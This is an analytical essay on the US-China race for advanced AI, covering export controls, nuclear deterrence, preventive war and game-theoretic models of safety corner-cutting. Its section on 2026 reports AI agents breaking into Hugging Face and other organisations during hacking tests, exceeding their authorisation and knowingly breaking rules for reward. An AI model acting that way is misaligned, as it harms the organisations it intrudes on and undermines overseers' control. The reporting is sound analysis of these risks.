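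Advocates of a lead in AI disagree about how fast armies can use new models. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability in weeks. Buchanan is more worried about delay. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he compares AI to the tank, which some armies helped invent and then failed to use well. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany used tanks to overrun France in 1940. Both views can be right, since an intelligence agency can start using a better hacking model almost at once, while an air force that wants autonomous aircraft has to buy them and retrain its pilots.

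Theft could quickly shorten a lead. Aschenbrenner thought that American AI companies were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their methods, some of which a researcher could explain in a one-hour call. A thief could also take the model itself. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled state hackers. A government that stole a finished model would be limited mainly by how much compute it had to run it. Unless security improves, some of what a country spends on developing AI faster will also advance its rival's programme.

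### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner claims that a state with superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. China and Russia could then no longer rely on the threat of retaliation.

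The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that an attacker would have to carry out an enormously complicated plan that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

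A missile defence that stops 99 per cent of incoming weapons would be unlikely to stop every warhead in a large nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through on average. If each warhead's chance of getting through were independent of the others, the chance of stopping all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the defence would have to stop each warhead with a probability of about 99.98 per cent. Real failures would not be independent, since a single flaw could let many warheads through, and no president could rule out such a flaw in a system that had never faced a real attack.

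Fearon's reasoning is less secure when applied to a machine far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty gives neither an American president grounds for confidence that a disarming strike would work nor a Chinese president grounds for confidence in surviving one.

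As far as anyone can foresee, a lead is more likely to help in cyber conflict or a conventional war over Taiwan than to cancel nuclear deterrence. Fearon is more worried that AI will let small groups build biological or chemical weapons and carry out mass subversion. Being ahead of China would do little against these threats, and might make them worse if the leading state's models leaked.

### Export controls

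A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that the United States would need to accelerate somewhat, but that the more it accelerated, the less time it would have to be careful. He favoured export controls on chips because they widen the gap without reducing that time.

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain countries without a government licence. The American rules of 2022 covered chips that combined great computing power with fast connections to other chips, because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it in China until stricter rules ended the sales in 2023. By then, engineers had found ways to train models despite the slower connections. Nvidia also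 sold China the H20, which is poor for training models but good for running them. That difference matters less now, because newer training methods involve running models a great deal. The United States and its allies also restrict the sale and repair of machines that make advanced chips.

The controls seem to have limited China's compute. An analysis that Anthropic cites found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also called the chip shortage a main obstacle. It is harder to say how far behind China would be without the controls. Its government was already spending heavily on chips before 2022, and its factories might have struggled anyway, though probably less with free access to foreign chips and machines.

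The controls' effect on models is less clear, since China is much closer to the US in models than in compute. Amodei told ChinaTalk that nobody designed the controls to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, including some 10,000 H100s, which were banned in China. Amodei thought the controls could stop a company from getting a million chips, because a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide.

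Chinese companies have found ways around American export controls on chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips and not their use from abroad. Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch.

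The American government has also relaxed the controls. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Aschenbrenner had not expected this. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his forecasts about politics. Permission to sell did not guarantee many sales, however. Datta (2026) notes in *China's challenge to US tech supremacy grows as AI race reshapes rivalry* that Beijing has discouraged purchases from Nvidia while spending billions on Chinese chips.

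Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei replied that China would probably catch up in chips in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period for AI would be over by 2030 at the latest. The case for strict export controls therefore depends heavily on how soon AI becomes powerful. If he is right about 2030, a stronger Huawei in 2037 would matter little. If AI changes the balance of power over several decades, the United States may be giving up its hold on the Chinese market for a temporary gain.

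### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wrote *2028* in May 2026 to argue for tighter controls. In its first scenario, the United States cracks down on smuggling, use of foreign data centres and distillation, and promotes its own AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. American security teams use this lead to repair their networks, more countries join the American side, and China has a stronger incentive to negotiate.

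In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes the rules further. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the poorer half of the world, which gives Beijing influence there, and Chinese hackers break into more American infrastructure.

Anthropic calls these scenarios hypothetical and gives no probabilities. It leaves out two possibilities that would weaken its case. Chinese companies could keep up even if the United States tightens the controls. Or the gap could widen as planned, and China could respond with force rather than accept what Anthropic itself describes as an overwhelming American advantage.

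A lead of 24 months also looks optimistic. The Institute for Progress's estimate of about 13 months without distillation assumed a sixteenfold compute advantage, but the study Anthropic cites projects only about an elevenfold one under stricter controls. Those figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they support the lower end of Anthropic's range. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies for customers and would gain from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its numbers but does not make them wrong.

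### Using a lead to buy safety

Many people who fear AI also want a lead, because they think it would give the leader time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could pause without falling behind, and each would have to fear the other's ambitions and mistakes. He added that the plan might prove futile. Aschenbrenner wrote of the option to "cash in" part of a lead, and Buchanan, on GZERO Media's podcast *The high-stakes race to control AI*, also argued for building a lead over China, then using it to put safety first.

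The plan works only if the lead is longer than the pause. A six-month pause would use up most or all of today's lead of six to nine months. Amodei acknowledged the limit in September 2026, when he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. The United States also cannot use the part of its lead that it needs for security to do more testing. If it needed a 12-month lead to be safe from China, a 13-month lead would leave it one month for extra testing.

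However, a pause might shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause. If Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models through distillation, they will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. Distillation normally shortens the lead, but it also makes the follower more dependent on the leader's progress.

Someone would also have to choose to use the time for safety. ChinaTalk summarizes Buchanan's view as being that leadership in compute gives the United States "time, not safety". Amodei points out that Congress could make all American companies slow down together, because they are under the same laws, but could not do this to Chinese companies. He also said that opponents of AI safety laws use competition with China as an argument against them. Politicians who believe that every month counts may want to protect a 12-month lead rather than use it to slow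 down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, because it has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

Extra care in one country also does little to prevent accidents in another. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. A Chinese company that reached the American companies' level 18 months later could make a mistake they had avoided, unless they had shared what they learned. Rendall and colleagues think the American companies would have good reason to share it. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

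Aschenbrenner hoped that a clear lead would also make an agreement possible. Once China knew it could not win, the United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules. He said the United States had built the nuclear non-proliferation system this way. The history is less encouraging than he suggests. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb until 1949, but the Soviet Union rejected its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, when both had large arsenals and the American lead had mostly gone.

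### Would a faster race be steadier?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for moving fast for a different reason. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she says war is most likely while states are unsure how strong each other's AI is. She builds on Robert Jervis's point about the security dilemma, that states assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private data centres. She thinks states would have a steadier idea of what to expect if they got through this period quickly and could follow each other's progress.

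She also thinks AGI could help keep the peace. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its own economy. Countries could build separate systems but agree on common assumptions and formats for these simulations. Their forecasts might then become more alike, even if they still had different aims.

Her main example of dangerous uncertainty is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the United States had the atomic bomb throughout that period, and the Soviet Union had it from 1949, 13 years before the worst crisis, over Cuba. This suggests that reaching AGI quickly might not end the uncertainty either.

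Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a state that reveals this information may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy, which seems right, since a government seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to reveal that it was close to one. Her reasoning supports publishing test results and tracking compute better than it supports racing, and it gives no reason for one country to be ahead. Because she expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, she may also have a slower pace in mind than Aschenbrenner wanted.

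### A rival that fears falling behind

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Policymakers in Washington can easily overlook the danger of losing while American models are ahead. At most one country can win a race for a decisive advantage. If American policy pushed China into a race it would otherwise have avoided, and China won, the United States would be worse off than if it had never started racing. China's strengths in electricity and manufacturing would also matter more the longer the race lasted.

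AI could lead to war in several ways. It might shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand part of the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear retaliation. A state's strength in AI is also hard to measure, so two governments could each think they were stronger and both choose to fight. For example, one might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks.

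The danger most closely tied to leadership is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects its position to get worse. Trager (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that if a state's new technology could shift the balance of power, its rivals may attack to stop it. An American lead meant as protection could then look to Beijing like a closing window, as Bauschard puts it. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that countries would be strongly tempted to disable each other's AI data centres before one of them gained a permanent lead.

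Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and political leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. These reasons are good for now but may not last. Leaders will find superintelligence harder to dismiss as AI becomes more powerful, and advocates of racing make a preventive attack easier to imagine when they persuade governments that superintelligence will decide everything. Rendall and colleagues themselves note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way in the rival country.

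A small model shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a rival values a future free from foreign domination at 1 and nuclear war at 0. Waiting has a value of W, which falls as domination becomes more likely or more frightening. A strike on the leader's data centres works with probability s, leads to nuclear war with probability n, and otherwise changes nothing. The strike is worth s + (1 − s − n)W, which is more than W only if

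W < s / (s + n)

Suppose a strike has a 40 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, and the rival values life under domination at 0.3. The rival would do better to strike if it thought domination more than about 48 per cent likely. If the strike had only a 10 per cent chance of working, that threshold would rise to about 95 per cent. If the leader could convince the rival that domination would be tolerable, with a value of 0.7 instead of 0.3, a strike with a 40 per cent chance of working would never be worthwhile. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the losses the rival would suffer in a successful strike, which would make attacking less attractive.

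A state that leads in AI can therefore protect itself by making an attack less likely to work or by making its lead less frightening. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, discusses both approaches, along with the threat of retaliation. States can harden or hide their AI facilities, and they can offer openness or shared technology. Mueller also stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack.

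Reassurance is the harder of the two, because a country with a decisive advantage could break any promise it had made while gaining it. The proposals from advocates of a lead are also hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Amodei's 2024 plan would have democracies use AI to defeat autocracies' censorship and help democratise them. Many people in China might welcome that, but its leaders would have good reason to fear it.

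Taiwan is a concrete example of the danger, because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Export controls may add to the risk, because if China cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips, it has much less to lose than its rival from a war that stops their production.

Those who favour a lead have two good replies. First, if the United States held back and China pulled ahead, there would still be a motive for preventive war, because the United States would have reason to attack before China's lead grew too large. Second, a narrow lead may be more dangerous than a wide one, since both countries could still hope to win and neither could slow down without risking defeat. Aschenbrenner thought that once the outcome was clear, China would prefer a deal to a hopeless attack. But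 while the United States was widening its lead, China could see this happening and might still be able to stop it.

A more modest lead would avoid much of this. Bauschard wants democracies to have enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression and defend themselves, which requires keeping up in the areas that matter and perhaps leading in some of them. Better cyber defence, for example, protects a country without threatening its rival's nuclear forces. A government that chose this course would have to give up hope of dominating its rivals and accept a strong China, but China would have less reason to attack.

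## Does racing make a catastrophe more likely?

Besides war, an AI race could end in disaster if the winner is in too much of a hurry to make its system safe and builds one it cannot control. In the break-even test, the only downside of racing is a higher chance of catastrophe, so if racing didn't raise that chance, there would be no reason to hold back.

Haste could cause a disaster in mostly mundane ways. A hurried developer spends less time testing a model, assigns fewer people and chips to safety research, and may drop a restraint that makes the model slower or less useful. Rendall and colleagues add that rivals in a race find it harder to work together on safety. Developers also disagree about what is safe, and if any of several could release a dangerous system, the least cautious one decides for everybody whether it is released. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI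 projects in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Better engineering would address only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe. AI with its own goals could take power, or a small group could use obedient AI to do so. Fear of a rival's AI could start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could bring down institutions that people depend on. Or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they had no real say. A reliable way to make AI do what its developers intend would remove the first danger, but preventing the others requires laws, treaties and habits that take time to develop however fast the technology moves.

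### A model of cutting corners

The standard model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, published in *AI & Society* 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

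A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A rival's lead valued at 0.5 in the break-even test corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety level s, the follower can beat it only by choosing a level below s − D. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

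s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ D/e

The leader takes as many precautions as this allows, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The results for a lead of 0.2 are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether or not it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
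| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The technology and the size of the lead are the same in every row. The danger grows because a follower that dreads losing will take bigger risks to win, and the leader has to take bigger risks to stay ahead.

With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent, which supports those who want a wide lead so that they have room to be careful. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but its derivation shows that only the follower's enmity affects the risk here. If the United States leads, it could therefore make its own programme safer by making an American victory less frightening to China. If a campaign to widen the lead also convinced Beijing that losing would be intolerable, the United States might have less room for caution than before.

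These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure the American lead on the same scale as safety precautions. Some precautions, such as protecting an AI system from theft, may slow development only a little. The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI whatever happens, so it cannot represent an agreement to wait.

### Does it help to know how close the race is?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually makes the race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, the winner depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. They compare three situations. The figures below come from applying their formulas to two teams.

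| Case | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how capable any team is, including itself, may already be ahead, in which case cutting safety would gain it nothing. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so do two teams that know they are nearly level. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for every team to know how capable all the teams are than for each to know only its own capability, as in the second row.

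Disaster is still possible when no team knows any team's capability. With five teams instead of two, and the other numbers as in the first row, the chance rises from 0 to 60 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger in this model, though there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

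The finding on information does not necessarily contradict Kreps, who thought the period before AGI would be steadier if governments could follow each other's progress. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what the others do, so knowing that the race is close can only tempt them to take more risk. Real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again.

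Later models allow for some of this. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which players can wait to learn more about a risky technology before using it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. A RAND review of such models lists this paper with work on how changes in information can promote cooperation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, more slowly than AI can. There is no danger until the best model exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge, because each can count on the other's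 fear of disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, so the firms' expectations of each other matter.

Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, since it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness helps because it lets each firm see when the other speeds up. This result is probably a better guide than the finding from the one-shot model, because developers do respond to each other. But it also suggests that American companies make pacing harder when they keep their strongest models in-house for a long time, as they often do.

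Firms may keep racing even when the risk of disaster is far higher than anyone else would accept. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk does not grow as the firms get further ahead of safety, racing together is more profitable than pacing together if the yearly risk of disaster is below the extra yearly growth in profits from racing. If profits would grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms raced and by 10 per cent when both paced themselves, both would make more money by racing at any risk below about 10 per cent a year. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

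### When are states trapped?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries developing AGI would face this dilemma. In its model, each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. A country with a normal programme has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

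A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. The gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is worth 1.6. With a cost of 1, both countries accelerate. With a cost of 2, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But mutual acceleration would also be stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too.

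That last result depends on the questionable assumption that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, under which joining a rival that has already started adds no danger. If a second racing programme added more than 1.6 to the harm in this example, a country should hold back even if its rival did not. Two reckless programmes give AI twice as many chances to escape control, though the second adds less danger if the first is already likely to end in disaster.

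The two countries also have to see the risk in the same way, as Abraham and colleagues assume they do. If one government put the cost at 1 and the other at 2, the first would accelerate regardless, and the second would then accelerate too. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start the race, so evidence about the danger is of limited use unless both governments believe it.

The countries have more reason to be careful if they make the choice repeatedly and AGI could arrive in any round. Each could hold back until the other accelerates, then accelerate in every later round. Suppose the cost is 1, and that in each round without AGI a country earns 1 if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, the threat of a permanent race can keep both careful, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.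 If the chance is 80 per cent, the threat is too weak, because AGI would probably arrive before the punishment had much effect. On this reasoning, restraint is easiest to agree on well before AGI, but politicians have less reason to think about it then.

Other models reach very different conclusions from different assumptions about what states want. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), states care more about their relative strength than about safety in absolute terms. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so all of them cut safety as far as they can. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the United States and China and found that in a single round each would sabotage the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

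*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It assigns a safety level of 0.85 to a state that races. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If two evenly matched states both stop racing, each can expect 1 − W/2. A state that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. So both do better by stopping if W is below 0.3. W plays the same role as enmity, and these models differ largely in how much worse they make losing safely than winning safely.

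### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, then change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows the payoffs to one state.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
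| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because of the catastrophic risks. This makes the race worse for everyone but gives neither state a reason to leave it. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not lead for long enough to dominate anyone, and the loser could steal the winner's models or attack its data centres. With this change, they conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy".

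That is true only in the strict sense, in which a dominant strategy has to be better than the alternative whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government should race if it sees even a 1 per cent chance that its rival will race regardless of what the government does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of their numbers, not the exact values, but the order is enough to produce this result.

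Their final set of numbers does change the answer. Each state now gets 5 if both hold back, compared with 3 if it races alone, so restraint is better when the rival is restrained too. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence in the same way. If r is the chance that the rival races, the expected payoff is 5(1 − r) from restraint and 3(1 − r) + r from racing, so restraint is better when r is below two thirds. A state that puts the chance at 80 per cent would still race, for an expected payoff of 1.4 instead of 1.

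The higher value may not be justified. It reflects the benefits of a working agreement, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, but two states that separately decide not to hurry would not get all of them. Until they have an agreement, a value closer to 3 seems more reasonable. The final table shows that states should cooperate if cooperation would work well, but the table can't establish that it would.

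Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other claim, that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, does more to close the gap. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too, while a state that holds back can still offer an agreement or threaten to respond. Suppose the rival races with probability a if one's own state holds back, and with probability b if one's own state races. Even without any added benefit from cooperation, restraint is worth 3(1 − a) and racing is worth 3 − 2b, so restraint is better if a is less than two thirds of b.

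If China were 90 per cent likely to race against a racing America, for example, American restraint would have to reduce that likelihood to below 60 per cent. With the higher value for mutual restraint, the threshold would be 76 per cent. American policy plausibly has some effect of this kind, but a reduction of a third is a lot to expect from restraint alone. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to move fast, and Beijing might see an American pause as a chance to overtake. How far China's plans depend on American behaviour is a factual question that can't be settled with a payoff table.

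Human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this consideration aside, but it could help their case more. If extinction is that much worse, a mutual race could be worth less than 0, the value they give to holding back alone, and a state should then hold back even if it were certain that its rival would race. As in the RAND model, however, this argument works only if a second racer makes extinction noticeably more likely.

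### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some advocates of racing reply that slowing AI development would also slow safety research. They argue that researchers need strong models to test safety methods, since methods that work on a weak model may fail on a much stronger one, and that strong models can do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to make more powerful systems safe.

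The fate of that plan suggests that competition can undermine good intentions. OpenAI had promised the team responsible 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the company had never kept the promise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. For example, a developer can test for dangerous abilities to learn when a model is too risky to release, but the test does little good if the developer cannot delay the release. They also point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

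The second point is weaker if AI also speeds up the research. If each generation of AI let researchers work twice as fast, they could do the same work in half the time. But developers would have to use their AI for this research, and in a race they have a strong reason to use it to build the next model instead.

The advocates' reply is therefore a good argument against stopping for many years while models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but not for hurrying past each new generation. If strong models are the best tools for safety research, developers should want to spend longer with them before building something more dangerous. The best time to slow down would be when models can do a lot of useful research but people can still reliably control them.

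### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, since caution depends on the size of the lead. Anthropic has also warned about the dangers of AI more loudly than most of its rivals, so the change is hard to blame on ignorance of the risks. However, dropping a pledge is not the same as changing behaviour, since a company might drop one it never expected to have to keep.

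Several months later, Anthropic and its main American rival, OpenAI, did slow down. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. OpenAI paused part of the training for its newest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Its models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

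In September OpenAI paused more of its training after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

These decisions count against the claim that competition always drives safety down to the minimum. A company that shelves a finished product while rivals are selling theirs loses money and customers. OpenAI also lacked a comfortable lead, since some rankings placed Anthropic's models level with or above its own.

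But the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and most were partial and short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers less than a week after it lifted the hold on its large training run. A company that slows down only after an accident will do reasonably well if the first accidents are small, as these were, but very badly if the first one is a catastrophe. Outsiders are also much more likely to hear about a pause than about a test that a company quietly shortened. The year's events show that competing companies can stop when they see a danger, but they are little evidence of how often companies miss one because they are rushing.

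By September, Amodei had called for a slower pace of frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had voiced their support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools needed to slow down, according to Fudenberg and Koh. They also report that some critics suspect government intervention would mostly protect the profits of the leading companies. Both views could be right, because a rule that made every company slow down would remove the fear of being overtaken and would also benefit whoever was ahead.

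### From companies to countries

Many models treat a country as a single developer. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choices of their companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a two-player race, acknowledges that private firms and smaller states may be players too. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

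The behaviour of companies is good evidence of how people act when they believe that a technology is dangerous and that a rival may get it first. Officials in a national programme would be under the same kind of pressure, and they might depend on the same engineers and safety tests. If a company's managers can talk themselves into skipping a test because a competitor is close, a ministry's managers could plausibly do the same.

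Companies and governments also differ in what they stand to lose. A company that loses the race loses money, while a government may fear for its independence, which suggests higher enmity and less caution between states. But a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, while a government that causes a disaster has to face the deaths of its own citizens. A government that took this seriously would accept much less risk than the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Which difference matters more is unclear and probably varies between governments.

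States also have no authority above them. Customers can leave a reckless company, courts can punish it, and a legislature can require every company to take the same precautions, so that none falls behind by being careful. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race to the bottom is much harder to stop this way when the racers are sovereign states. Pauses by two companies under American law are therefore weak evidence that Washington and Beijing would both pause.

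Much of the pressure on American companies to cut corners may come from each other, so international competition should not be blamed for all of it. OpenAI's closest rivals are other American companies, which are often only weeks or a few months behind it, while public Chinese models trail by six to nine months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the gap to the closest rival is what forces the leader to take risks. A law like the one Amodei described, which slowed all American developers down together, would relieve the pressure they put on each other without China's agreement.

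## Is China racing, and does the answer matter?

Congress could slow American AI companies down without China's agreement, but many politicians would oppose this because they think China is racing to build superintelligence first. China is certainly competing in AI. Its government wants AI in every industry, chips that no foreign country can withhold, and more capable armed forces. A race to superintelligence would also require China to put being first ahead of caution and other uses for its scarce chips. Much of the argument about Chinese intentions is confused because one side describes the broader competition while the other denies that China is racing to superintelligence.

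### Evidence that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued for years that the story of a race is largely American. His 2026 chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, compares the rhetoric of a race with how China invests and whether it concentrates its resources. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

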